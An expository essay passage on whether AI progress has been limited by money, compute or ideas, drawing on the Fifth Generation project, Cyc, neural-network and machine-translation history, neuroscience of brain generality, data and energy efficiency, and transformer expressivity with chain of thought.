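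Checking also takes much less compute than relying on scale alone. Doing each step twice and comparing the results only doubles the compute. Cutting mistakes to a tenth through scale would take about 3 million times the compute if mistakes fell in proportion to the part of the loss above the floor in the 2022 formula, though nobody has shown that they do.

Majority voting among von Neumann's three machines corrected errors because the machines rarely made the same one. But three copies of a language model may all misread an instruction in the same way and agree on the wrong answer. Checks work best when they come from outside the model, such as running a program it wrote or verifying its proof. A business plan can't be tested this way, so an error in its second step may not show up for a year.

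If unreliability is an engineering problem, better checks should let machines finish steadily longer tasks, including unfamiliar ones. This explanation would be doubtful if machines made almost no mistakes on familiar work but still failed whenever they had to work out for themselves what counted as a mistake.

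## Whether past stalls were failures of money or of ideas

The history of artificial intelligence is a rough test of whether the field stalled for lack of money or lack of ideas. If money was the problem, the best-funded projects should have gone furthest, and if ideas were, a sound method should have worked soon after somebody found it. Governments and companies spent heavily on methods that many researchers doubted, while a method that now works very well was known for 25 years before computers and data were adequate for it.

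### A machine for making inferences

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, after three years of study and more than a hundred committee meetings. Officials wanted Japan to lead in computing rather than catch up with other countries. According to an official account relayed in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993), the ministry spent about 8 billion yen on the first three years, 22 billion on the next four and 25 billion on the last four. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) gives the total as 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million, and the staff as around 100 young engineers.

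The planners chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer deduces answers from them. Each use of a rule, such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because he is a man, is one logical inference, and the project measured speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. A workstation of the time ran at about 100,000 LIPS. The target was a machine with 1,000 processors that ran at between 100 million and a billion.

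This was a deductive procedure on much faster hardware, so the combinatorial explosion would soon use up the extra speed.

John McCarthy favoured logic himself, but he doubted that Japan's Fifth Generation project could meet all its goals. His *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) discussed a book that predicted substantial success for the project. McCarthy thought that building parallel machines for logic was straightforward engineering and would almost certainly work, but that common sense, another of the goals, needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT, the institute that ran the project, he asked who was working on common sense and was told "no-one".

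McCarthy was right about both. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Tärnlund put the speed of the finished machines at about 100 million LIPS, although he noted that these "may not quite be the original LIPS". By then the engineers had replaced Prolog, the logic language they began with, because it was poorly suited to parallel processing. *Evaluation Report* (1992) credits parallel processing with getting the project to its target.

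Edward Feigenbaum, co-author of the book that McCarthy reviewed, later assessed the project with a colleague in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum and Shrobe, 1993). By his account, the machines reached 150 million LIPS, but the applications were only demonstrations that nobody put to regular use. He wrote that the computer manufacturers that had lent staff became disenchanted because the project produced few useful applications and its language was outside the mainstream. ICOT gave away much of its software, but large programs ran properly only on the project's own machines. By 1994 its engineers had adapted the language to ordinary workstations (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994, *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*).

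Defenders of the Fifth Generation project answer that critics judge it by the wrong goal. In *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, Ueda (2018), who designed the language on which the final system was based, describes the project's technical goal as parallel inference. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that specialists thought the project had veered away from artificial intelligence towards parallel processing and logic programming. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes systems for legal reasoning and program writing, which ICOT considered good enough for practical use. Thayer Watkins repeats a newspaper's claim that the project trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

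Shapiro (1992), an outside computer scientist who had visited ICOT at the start, agreed that the project had reached its technical goals but not that it had shown logic programming to be superior. He blamed this shortcoming partly on too little time to develop applications, and more on having ICOT's own staff write them instead of people who needed them. He proposed fifty research grants of 10 million yen a year each, which would have taken about a tenth of the project's average annual budget. He quoted his 1982 report, in which he had predicted that success would depend on a promising path of research and not on the amount of money invested.

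These explanations are fair to the engineers. But a roughly thousandfold gain in speed did not make the programs noticeably more general, as one would expect if speed was not the main thing missing. The project is weaker evidence against logic as a route to human-level intelligence, because hardly anyone there tried to give the machines everyday knowledge.

### Writing down common sense

Douglas Lenat did try to give a program the knowledge every adult has. He began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium that American computer companies had set up partly in response to the Japanese project. He agreed with Bar-Hillel that programs lacked this knowledge, but he thought people could write enough of it down. His staff entered statements in a formal language, for example that people stop buying things once they die. Lenat expected that after about ten years, Cyc would contain enough knowledge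 to read ordinary text and learn the rest with little help.

In a well-known demonstration of what he had in mind, someone searches a collection of photographs for a happy person, and Cyc finds one with the caption "A man watching his daughter take her first steps". No word in the caption means "happy". Cyc can make the connection only because its rules include that parents love their children and that people enjoy seeing those they love achieve something.

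In 1986 Lenat expected Cyc to take about 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the eventual effort at 2,000 person-years and $200 million, for about 30 million assertions. Cyc found some paying users, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to help researchers find suitable patients for studies, but it never became able to educate itself by reading.

One defence of Cyc is that its budget was small, enough for about fifty people at a time over forty years. But Lenat's plan implied that each piece of knowledge would make the next one easier to add. If Cyc had been close to that point, its progress should have sped up visibly even on a modest budget. Outsiders cannot check well whether it did, because the company that took over Cyc kept most of its work private and published few tests. General-purpose deduction was also so slow that the designers added more than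 a thousand special-purpose reasoning programs to avoid it.

Lenat's last paper, written with Gary Marcus in 2023, gives a better defence of Cyc. Cyc can list the steps that led to an answer, so a person can check them, whereas a language model's explanation may have little to do with how it produced its answer. This is a good reason to want something like Cyc in a hospital, but it does not show that hand-written assertions would ever have produced general intelligence. Cyc is the strongest evidence from any single project that they would not.

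### From one layer to eight

Neural networks first stalled over a problem that money could not solve. A perceptron, the single-layer network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, answers "yes" if its weighted inputs plus a constant add up to more than zero. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out in 1969 that no perceptron can tell whether two inputs are different. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar give the short proof. With weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b, the perceptron would have to meet four conditions:

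- For inputs 0 and 0, the answer is no, so b < 0.
- For inputs 1 and 0, the answer is yes, so w₁ + b > 0.
- For inputs 0 and 1, the answer is yes, so w₂ + b > 0.
- For inputs 1 and 1, the answer is no, so w₁ + w₂ + b < 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is larger and so also positive, which contradicts the last condition. A perceptron can therefore get at most three of the four cases right.

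A second layer of units removes the problem, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train one. Backpropagation solved this by starting from the error in the network's answer and working backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed. Paul Werbos described it for neural networks in his 1974 thesis, which few people noticed, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

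By 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs had used backpropagation to train a network with about 10,000 weights to read handwritten digits. Training on 7,291 examples took three days, and the network misread 5 per cent of new digits. In 2012 AlexNet, which had 60 million weights, was trained with the same basic method on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its top five guesses at what a photograph showed were all wrong 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the next best entry in the competition.

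In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's network and changed one thing at a time, which lets us separate some of the causes. His copy misclassified about 4.1 per cent of the digits.

| What changed by 2012 | How much it changed | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | Two chips trained AlexNet in under six days. The Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 would have needed about eight years at its top speed. | A half-size AlexNet that fitted on one chip made 1.2 percentage points more errors. |
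| Labelled data | From 7,291 digits to 1.2 million photographs | Seven times as many digits cut the 1989 network's error to about 3 per cent. |
| Training techniques | Simpler units, altered copies of the images, and switching off random units during training | Modern techniques cut the 1989 network's error to about 1.6 per cent with the original digits. |
| Data and techniques together | Both changes to the 1989 network | The error fell to about 1.25 per cent. |

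On these digits, then, techniques helped more than data did. Data probably mattered more for photographs, since a network with 60 million weights can memorise a small collection. Dan Cireşan and colleagues showed in 2010 that old techniques could do well with enough computing power. They used graphics processors to train large networks with ordinary backpropagation and many distorted copies of the digits, and the networks misread only 35 of 10,000 digits in a standard test.

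One of the new techniques addressed a gap in understanding. Units in the 1980s often used an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than a quarter. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes from layer to layer, so unless large weights compensate, the signal that reaches a layer ten steps back is at most 0.25^10, or about a millionth, of its original size, and the early layers barely learn. AlexNet's units output zero for negative totals and leave positive totals unchanged, so the slope is 1 whenever a unit is active. In a small test, this made training six times as fast. A programmer in 1986 could have made the change in one line, but few people had computers fast enough to train networks in which it mattered.

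The cost of computing was not an absolute barrier for the whole period either. In 1997 the American government's ASCI Red supercomputer could do a trillion operations a second, enough in theory to train AlexNet in about six days. But it cost roughly $50 million, and the government used it to simulate nuclear weapons. Researchers with an unfashionable method were unlikely to get access to it, and they had no collection of a million labelled photographs to train on. The main barrier was a missing method between 1969 and 1986, and mostly cost and data after that. Some techniques were still missing in the later period, and faster computers made them easier to find.

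### Translation by another route

Machine translation research lost nearly all its American funding after a government committee reviewed it in 1966. In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM had demonstrated a program that translated 49 selected Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words. Newspapers were enthusiastic, and the American government spent about $20 million on such research over the next decade. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) then concluded that machines translated more slowly and less accurately than people and cost more. It also found no shortage of human translators, so demand for machine translation was weak.

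Work on translation by hand-written rules continued elsewhere and in a few companies. A Canadian system translated weather forecasts for many years, helped by the forecasts' small vocabulary and repetitive sentences. In 1976 the European Commission bought a more general system, mainly to produce rough drafts. The method had money and buyers for decades after ALPAC without becoming good at translating ordinary text. Fuchi (1987), a leader of the Fifth Generation project, still called logic programming "extremely well suited to natural language processing" in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*.

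The next year, a group at IBM proposed using statistics instead. Its program learned word translations from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French, so nobody had to write a dictionary. Suppose the program is given two pairs of phrases, "la maison" with "the house" and "la fleur" with "the flower". At first, each French word in a pair might match either English word. But "la" and "the" occur together in both pairs, so the program gives that match a higher probability. That makes "maison" the more likely match for "house". The program repeats the calculation until the probabilities settle.

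A reviewer of the IBM group's 1988 conference paper on statistical translation objected that "the crude force of computers is not science". Warren Weaver had suggested the approach in 1949, but researchers soon dropped it on theoretical grounds. In 1990 the IBM group said the true obstacles had been weak computers and a lack of machine-readable text. Computers had become about 100,000 times as fast since 1950.

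Google offered statistical translation to the public in 2006. When it switched to neural networks in 2016, its researchers reported that human judges found about 60 per cent fewer errors on several major language pairs. Training the network for one pair took about six days on 96 graphics processors.

More money after 1966 might have paid for typing bilingual text into computers, and somebody might have returned to Weaver's idea sooner. But a grant for translation research could not have made computers thousands of times faster, and most applicants wanted to write better rules. ALPAC was right that the existing approach had stalled, though it could not have known that another would work later.

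### Whether the cuts caused the stalls

Researchers at a 1984 conference warned of an "AI winter", in which disappointment would lead to severe funding cuts and then to the end of serious research. People now use the term for the cuts of the mid-1970s and for those that began around 1987. If the cuts caused the stalls, progress should have slowed after funding fell.

In the best-documented cases, research ran into trouble before funding was cut. Bar-Hillel declared high-quality automatic translation unattainable six years before ALPAC reported. Dreyfus wrote that work had stalled in several parts of the field eight years before Lighthill did. Lighthill's report ended most British support, but a shortage of money in Britain cannot explain why American programs also failed to move beyond small problems.

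American funding changed partly for reasons unrelated to results. A 1969 law, the Mansfield Amendment, limited military research money to work with a direct military use, and by 1974 large grants for open-ended research on artificial intelligence were hard to get. But the historian Thomas Haigh argues that there was no first AI winter. The field's main American society had about 1,200 members in 1973, twice as many as in 1969, and membership nearly tripled to 3,500 by 1978. It is therefore hard to blame the decade's modest progress on a shortage of researchers.

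The second round of cuts followed a commercial boom. By 1985 companies were spending more than a billion dollars a year on artificial intelligence, largely on expert systems, which apply rules that programmers collect from specialists. One of them, XCON, saved the computer maker Digital Equipment an estimated $40 million over six years by working out which parts each customer's order needed. But the rules were expensive to keep up to date, and the programs could make absurd mistakes on unusual cases. In 1987 the market for specialized computers that ran these programs collapsed, because ordinary workstations had become as fast and cost less. The buyers had money, but after trying expert systems, most gave them up because of what the programs could not do.

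Funding cuts can still prolong a stall. Few funders would support neural networks in the 1970s, and Werbos's account of how to train them might have attracted more attention if more people had been working on them.

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar define a "winter regime" as one in which a method faces at least two of three kinds of limit: on what it can represent, how much computation it needs, and how reliably it can learn from the available examples. They do not claim that these limits alone caused the cuts. Their definition depends on "realistic data and compute budgets", so a method can leave the winter regime because somebody improves it or because budgets grow, and both have happened in the history of neural networks.

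### Dividing the credit for recent progress

Language models provide better data than the older cases because researchers have recorded how much compute went into many of the models. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Compute grew even faster, and they attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to it.

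*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, casts doubt on what it means to divide progress between computing power and ideas. Algorithms had been estimated to have become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the researchers looked for the source of this gain by removing innovations from small models. The innovations they tested explained less than a factor of 10, and a survey of others added less than another factor of 10, which left most of the gain unexplained. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, at a range of sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. When they included this effect, they could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch to transformers.

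A new idea can make little difference on a small computer but become much more valuable as compute grows. Suppose an old and a new method have the same error with one unit of compute. As compute C grows, the old method's error falls as C^−0.10 and the new one's as C^−0.12. The old method then needs C^1.2 units to match the new method's error at C units, which is C^0.2 times as much compute.

| Compute available to the new method | Extra compute the old method needs to match it |
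|---|---|
| 1 unit | None |
| 100,000 units | 10 times |
| 10 billion units | 100 times |

Suppose a laboratory moves from the old method with 1 unit of computing to the new method with 10^10 units, and the result is as good as the old method would give with 10^12. If the laboratory buys the computers first, they account for a factor of 10^10 and the new method for the remaining factor of 100. If it adopts the new method first, the method changes nothing at 1 unit, and the computers seem to account for the whole improvement. The credit each change gets depends on which came first, so no single percentage is correct.

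A researcher with one unit of compute would also have had no reason to prefer the new method, so a shortage of money can look like a shortage of ideas, as Moravec complained. The reverse happens when researchers with a poor method ask for a larger budget and nobody can prove that the money would not have been enough. Historians also know which neglected ideas eventually worked, but not how many others would have worked with the same resources.

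In the older cases, most of the resources that ended the stalls also came from outside artificial intelligence budgets. People who played video games paid for the development of graphics processors, the Canadian government paid for the translations that IBM used, and ordinary people took and shared the photographs that researchers labelled. The Fifth Generation project and Cyc had substantial budgets, but cheaper computers and more text did little for them because their methods could not make good use of either. Neural networks and statistical translation improved as those resources grew, without needing a theory of intelligence. So money was not enough without a method that could use it, and those two methods needed more than any research grant of the time could have supplied.

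## Whether the brain's generality comes from special organisation or from size

Descartes and Dreyfus both traced human versatility to the way the mind is organised, and research on brains can test that idea. If the brain handles many subjects because it repeats one general mechanism many times, a machine with a similar mechanism might only need more of it. But if the brain depends on special parts that evolution arranged, builders may have to discover what those parts do, and they will not learn this by making a network bigger.

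### One circuit for every sense

The cerebral cortex is the folded sheet of nerve tissue, a few millimetres thick, that covers most of the human brain. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole sheet is made of repeated copies of one basic circuit, a narrow column of about a hundred neurons running from its top to its bottom. On his account, one area handles vision and another hearing mainly because they are connected to different parts of the nervous system.

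The computer entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins later took Mountcastle to mean that every region runs a common algorithm. According to The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, however, Mountcastle claimed only that the columns process signals in a similar way. If the regions do share an algorithm, an engineer could copy it, but similar circuits can also run many different algorithms, as computer chips do.

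The columns are not identical either. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* compared 18 areas in four mice and found zones that differed in how their neurons were packed. This weakens the claim of strict uniformity, but it doesn't settle whether the areas work alike, because circuits that differ in density can still do the same kind of calculation.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

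A more direct test is to give one brain area the input that another normally receives. In newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT cut the normal connections to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex developed with signals from the retina.

Auditory cortex normally maps sounds in one dimension, from low pitch to high. In rewired ferrets, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found a two-dimensional map of the visual field there instead (*A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*). Many cells in normal visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, and cells that respond best to the same angle lie together. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found a rougher version of this grouping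 in the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets.

| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning of cells to the angle of an edge | Sharp | Equally sharp | No response to images |
| Points where cells for all angles meet, per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | None |
| Clusters of neurons connected to one injection site | 12 | 12 | 4 |

Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1992), in *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, found other shortcomings in the rewired cells, which responded more weakly and slowly than cells in visual cortex do, and to larger parts of the visual field.

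An animal may have cells that respond to light without seeing with them, so in a later experiment the researchers rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light shown to the normal side. When they then showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went the way they had learned for lights. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that a ferret that experienced the light as a sound should have gone the other way. The ferrets still responded correctly after surgeons destroyed the usual visual pathway on that side, but lost the ability when the surgeons destroyed the rewired auditory cortex as well. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though with less acuity than normal ferrets. However, Georgia State University reports that the rewiring impaired the hearing that this cortex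 still supported.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but deny that cortex can take on any job. Visual and auditory cortex already share a basic design, in which signals from the thalamus arrive in one layer, where some neurons amplify them and others dampen them. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked in prefrontal cortex, which lacks the features that the sensory areas share. Makin and Krakauer also point out that most babies who have a stroke around the time of birth have lifelong disabilities, although they have undamaged cortex that could take over if any part could do any job. When a stroke destroys language areas on the left, the matching areas on the right sometimes take over, but these areas also help with language in healthy people.

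The ferret experiments are therefore good evidence that one design can serve at least two senses, but weak evidence that it could serve every kind of thought. Similarly, engineers designed the transformer for translation and later used it for pictures and sound with few changes.

### A primate brain with more neurons

The human brain may differ from other primates' brains only in size. Herculano-Houzel (2016), in *The human advantage*, argues that human brains are built by the same rules as those of other primates, and that humans owe their abilities to having more neurons in the cerebral cortex than any other species. Her group counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, marking the nuclei that come from neurons and counting a sample.

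Among rodents, a brain with twice as many neurons weighs about three times as much, because the neurons are bigger too. Among primates, the weight only doubles. A brain as heavy as a human's would therefore have about 12 billion neurons if it scaled like a rodent's and about 93 billion if it scaled like a primate's. In a 2009 study, Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group counted an average of 86 billion neurons in four men's brains.

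That well-known figure is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that the average for men could lie between 73 and 99 billion neurons, because only four brains were measured. The only other such study he found, of five elderly women, gave an average of 67 billion. The women's brains were lighter, but the primate rule still predicts about 80 billion neurons for brains of that weight. Even the lower count is far closer to the primate prediction than to the rodent one, so the main conclusion holds.

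The human brain also looks ordinary in its proportions. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* reports that the prefrontal region, which is important for planning, holds the same share of neurons in people as in other primates. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* found that the human ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is not the highest among primates. The human cortex does stand out in its total number of neurons, which Neuroscience News gives as 16 billion, compared with 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees.

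Whales are a problem for the claim that the number of cortical neurons explains human intelligence. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as humans have. Scaling rules from related land animals predict far fewer, so the estimate may be wrong. If it is right, a very large number of cortical neurons is not enough for human-level intelligence.

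People have only about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, yet they can do much more. Culture may partly explain this. Bakshi cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that people are distinctive because they copy one another accurately enough for knowledge to accumulate over generations. A slightly better learner can then come to know vastly more. A machine that learns from books starts with much of this knowledge, whether or not it resembles a brain.

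### What brains have before they learn

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tasks about space, quantity and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded about 68 per cent of the time. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children succeeded 74 per cent of the time and the apes about 35 per cent. If the human brain were only a larger general-purpose learner, the children should have done better on both kinds of task, so the results suggest that evolution specialised human brains for learning from other people. But the children may also have had an advantage on the social tasks because they had lived among people for two years and the testers were human.

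Newborns have had little time to learn. As Transformer notes, babies only minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face. In 2009 Véronique Izard and colleagues played newborns sequences of sounds in groups of four or twelve, and the babies looked longer at pictures with the matching number of objects. Brenden Lake and colleagues argued in 2017 that machines would need a similar head start, with basic expectations about objects and people.

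Not every reported innate preference has been replicated. A 2007 study found that babies under a year old preferred a puppet that helped another climb a hill to one that pushed it down. When 37 laboratories repeated the test with 567 babies, 49 per cent chose the helper, about what chance would produce. Some innate preferences are well established, but there are probably fewer than the individual studies suggest.

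The cortex also depends on older parts of the brain. Nearly all its sensory signals except smell come through the thalamus, and structures beneath the cortex produce much of the fear, reward and alertness that direct its learning. Experiments on mice rewired so that fibres from the eyes reached the auditory thalamus show this dependence. A chemical gradient already present there guided the fibres into order. The mice also learned to fear a light faster than normal mice do, probably because the auditory thalamus has strong connections to the brain's fear circuits.

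A machine also needs something to do these jobs, though it doesn't need a thalamus. Developers choose what a network is trained to predict and what it is rewarded for. Nobody knows how many such signals a machine would need to learn the full range of adult work. It could be a few or several hundred.

Recent comparisons between species have found differences that counting neurons would not reveal. In 2025 Katherine Bryant and colleagues compared the long-distance connections of the cortex in people, chimpanzees and macaques. The patterns unique to people were mostly in the temporal and parietal lobes, at the sides and towards the back of the brain, in areas associated with language and social thought. In the same year, Alexander Starr and Hunter Fraser used gene activity data from more than a million neurons in six species. They found that the most common type of neuron in the cortex had evolved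 unusually fast in the human lineage.

Neither study shows that these changes cause human intelligence, and some may be side effects of growing a larger brain. But the changes make it hard to argue that the human brain is just a chimpanzee brain with more neurons. Size and organisation changed together in human evolution, so engineers cannot learn from the brain which of the two would have been enough on its own.

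### The words a child hears

Whatever makes the brain general also makes it quick to learn. A child who hears about 21,000 words a day, a generous estimate, will have heard 100 million by age thirteen. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as many as the child hears.

Since 2023, researchers have run an annual competition called BabyLM, in which entrants train language models on no more than 100 million words. The best entries in the first year did better on its tests than some models trained on trillions of words. The winner in 2024, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Its scores were uneven:

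- **Grammar.** Given pairs such as "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim", it preferred the correct sentence about 86 per cent of the time. Individual people agree with the intended answer about 89 per cent of the time.
- **Knowledge of the world.** On a test of basic facts about objects, people and space, it scored about 58 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

Grammar therefore does not seem to require the trillions of words on which companies train their models. This finding does not extend to knowledge of the world, and none of these small models can converse or reason like a thirteen-year-old. The organisers also found that entries using more computing power tended to score higher with the same amount of text. Some had gone through the text hundreds of times, and from 2025 the rules allowed only ten passes.

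Children learn about the world from more than words. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves. The total is about 10^14 bytes, roughly twice the size of the text used to train Llama 3.1. Most of it is repetitive, since a wall looks much the same from one second to the next, and blind children learn to speak and reason without it. Still, pictures help with some things. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head and the words spoken nearby. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the right picture 62 per cent of the time.

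### Twenty watts

The gap in energy is also large, though its size depends on what one counts. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million GPU hours on chips that draw up to 700 watts each. At full power, that comes to about 21,600 megawatt-hours, roughly 6,200 times as much as the brain uses.

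However, Meta had to train the model only once, and any number of copies can use the result, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. Once trained, a model is much closer to a brain in the energy it uses. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant took 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. Few people could write a page of prose in that time. Hard problems that need long reasoning take far more energy, but developers can buy electricity, so this part of the gap is a matter of cost.

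### What a genome could carry

A child learns from about 100 million words, while a model is trained on trillions. Critics such as Sutskever take this gap as a sign that people have a better method of learning. Another explanation is that evolution did part of the training and passed on the result in the genome. The comparison would then be unfair, because the model has to get from its data both what a child inherits and what a child learns.

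The genome limits how much information evolution can have passed on. It has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter carries 2 bits and the whole genome holds 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. The brain has 86 billion neurons and at least 10^14 connections. Naming the neuron at the end of a connection takes about 36 bits, so a list of all the connections would need at least 3.6 × 10^15 bits, about 580,000 times what the genome can hold. By one estimate from 2014, only about 8 per cent of the genome does anything that evolution has preserved. That leaves about 64 megabytes, which also have to describe the rest of the body. For comparison, the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 810,000 megabytes.

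The genome therefore cannot hold anything like the detailed knowledge in a trained network. It can hold rules for growing a brain, a good inductive bias and some innate preferences, because a short description can produce a large and orderly structure. In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with networks that classify pictures. They trained a small network, which served as a kind of genome, to generate the weights of a much larger one. Even when this "genome" was hundreds of times smaller than the full set of weights, the large network could do nearly as well as a fully trained one before it had seen any examples.

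This brings the two explanations closer together. If evolution's contribution fits into some tens of megabytes, it must consist mostly of compact rules for how to build a learner and what it should attend to. Such rules are much the same as the principle that critics say is missing. But a compact rule can take a great deal of computation to find. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history had performed about 10^41 operations, some five million billion times the computation that went into GPT-4. Much of natural selection acted on traits such as teeth and immune systems, so engineers who aim directly at intelligence should need far less computation, though nobody can say how much less.

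Developers can also use training to find such a bias. In work published in 2025, Thomas McCoy and Tom Griffiths trained a network on thousands of small artificial languages to make it good at learning new ones. It could then learn an unfamiliar language of the same kind from a few examples, which an ordinary network could not do. The languages were very simple, but the result shows that a network can acquire a useful bias from experience without anyone stating the principle behind it.

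### Why brains do not set the rules for machines

Bakshi points out that human intelligence is the only example of general intelligence we can study. Observation alone therefore can't show which of its features are necessary for general intelligence and which are accidental. Human brains run on 20 watts because our ancestors had to find food, and they learn from little experience because childhood is short. Machines don't have these constraints. A machine can read for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes, and one copy can transfer what it has learned exactly to every other copy.

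How much the efficiency gap matters therefore depends on how many examples of the work are available. Grammar and common programming tasks have plenty, so developers can give a machine 100,000 times as much experience as a person needs, and the difficulty is the cost. For the learning on the job that Sutton stressed, spending more can't provide that much experience of one particular office. A machine can manage such work only if what it has learned elsewhere carries over, or if it can learn nearly as quickly as a person.

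## Whether trained networks have escaped the old limits

Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Fodor doubted that a program could interpret words in context, pick out the facts that matter, or cope with a problem nobody had prepared it for. They were thinking mainly of programs that follow hand-written rules. Language models learn from text instead, and researchers have tested them on all three abilities. Other researchers have worked out mathematically what the design of these models allows them to compute.

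### How a transformer finds what is relevant

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which represent each word as a list of numbers and change these lists in one layer after another. Within each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different words. For "pen" in "The box was in the pen", the network gives each earlier word a score, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes information from the words in those proportions. If "box" gets 0.6 and "in" gets 0.3, these two words change the list for "pen" the most, and can move it towards the meaning "playpen". Training sets the weights that produce the scores.

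Fodor thought a program would get stuck if it checked everything it knew before each step. A transformer does check everything, but each check takes little computation. With 100,000 words in view, one attention operation compares the current word with all of them, which takes about 13 million multiplications if each comparison needs 128. A large model might do 10,000 such operations for each word it writes, and a chip that does 10^14 operations a second could finish them in a few milliseconds. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, and the simplest transformers use every weight for every word.

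Considering everything at once is therefore feasible on this scale. This does not guarantee that the scores favour the right words, and only tests can show how often they do. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test that resembles Bar-Hillel's example. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. By 2019 a trained network could answer about 90 per cent of the original questions. Researchers then wrote a much larger set and removed questions answerable by simple word association. GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent on this set in 2023, compared with about 94 per cent for people.

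### What a model can work out in one pass

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 5. The ball moves to place 3, then to 5, then to 2. Each step depends on the one before, and the list of swaps could be a thousand long. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it must answer without writing out intermediate steps, it has the same number of rounds of calculation however long the list is.

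Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Unless TC⁰ equals a class that most complexity theorists believe is larger, tracking five cups through a list of swaps is outside TC⁰, and no choice of weights would let such a transformer handle every list correctly.

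Writing down intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, does get round it. The model writes "3", reads it back together with the next swap, writes "5", and then writes "2". How much this helps depends on how many steps the model may write for an input of n words:

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can compute, under standard assumptions |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more, but not whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
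| About n | Any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| About n² | Whether the route exists |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P |

P covers every tractable yes-or-no problem, so the design of the transformer rules none of them out. But the proof uses a slightly idealised transformer, and it shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps may take too much computation to be practical.

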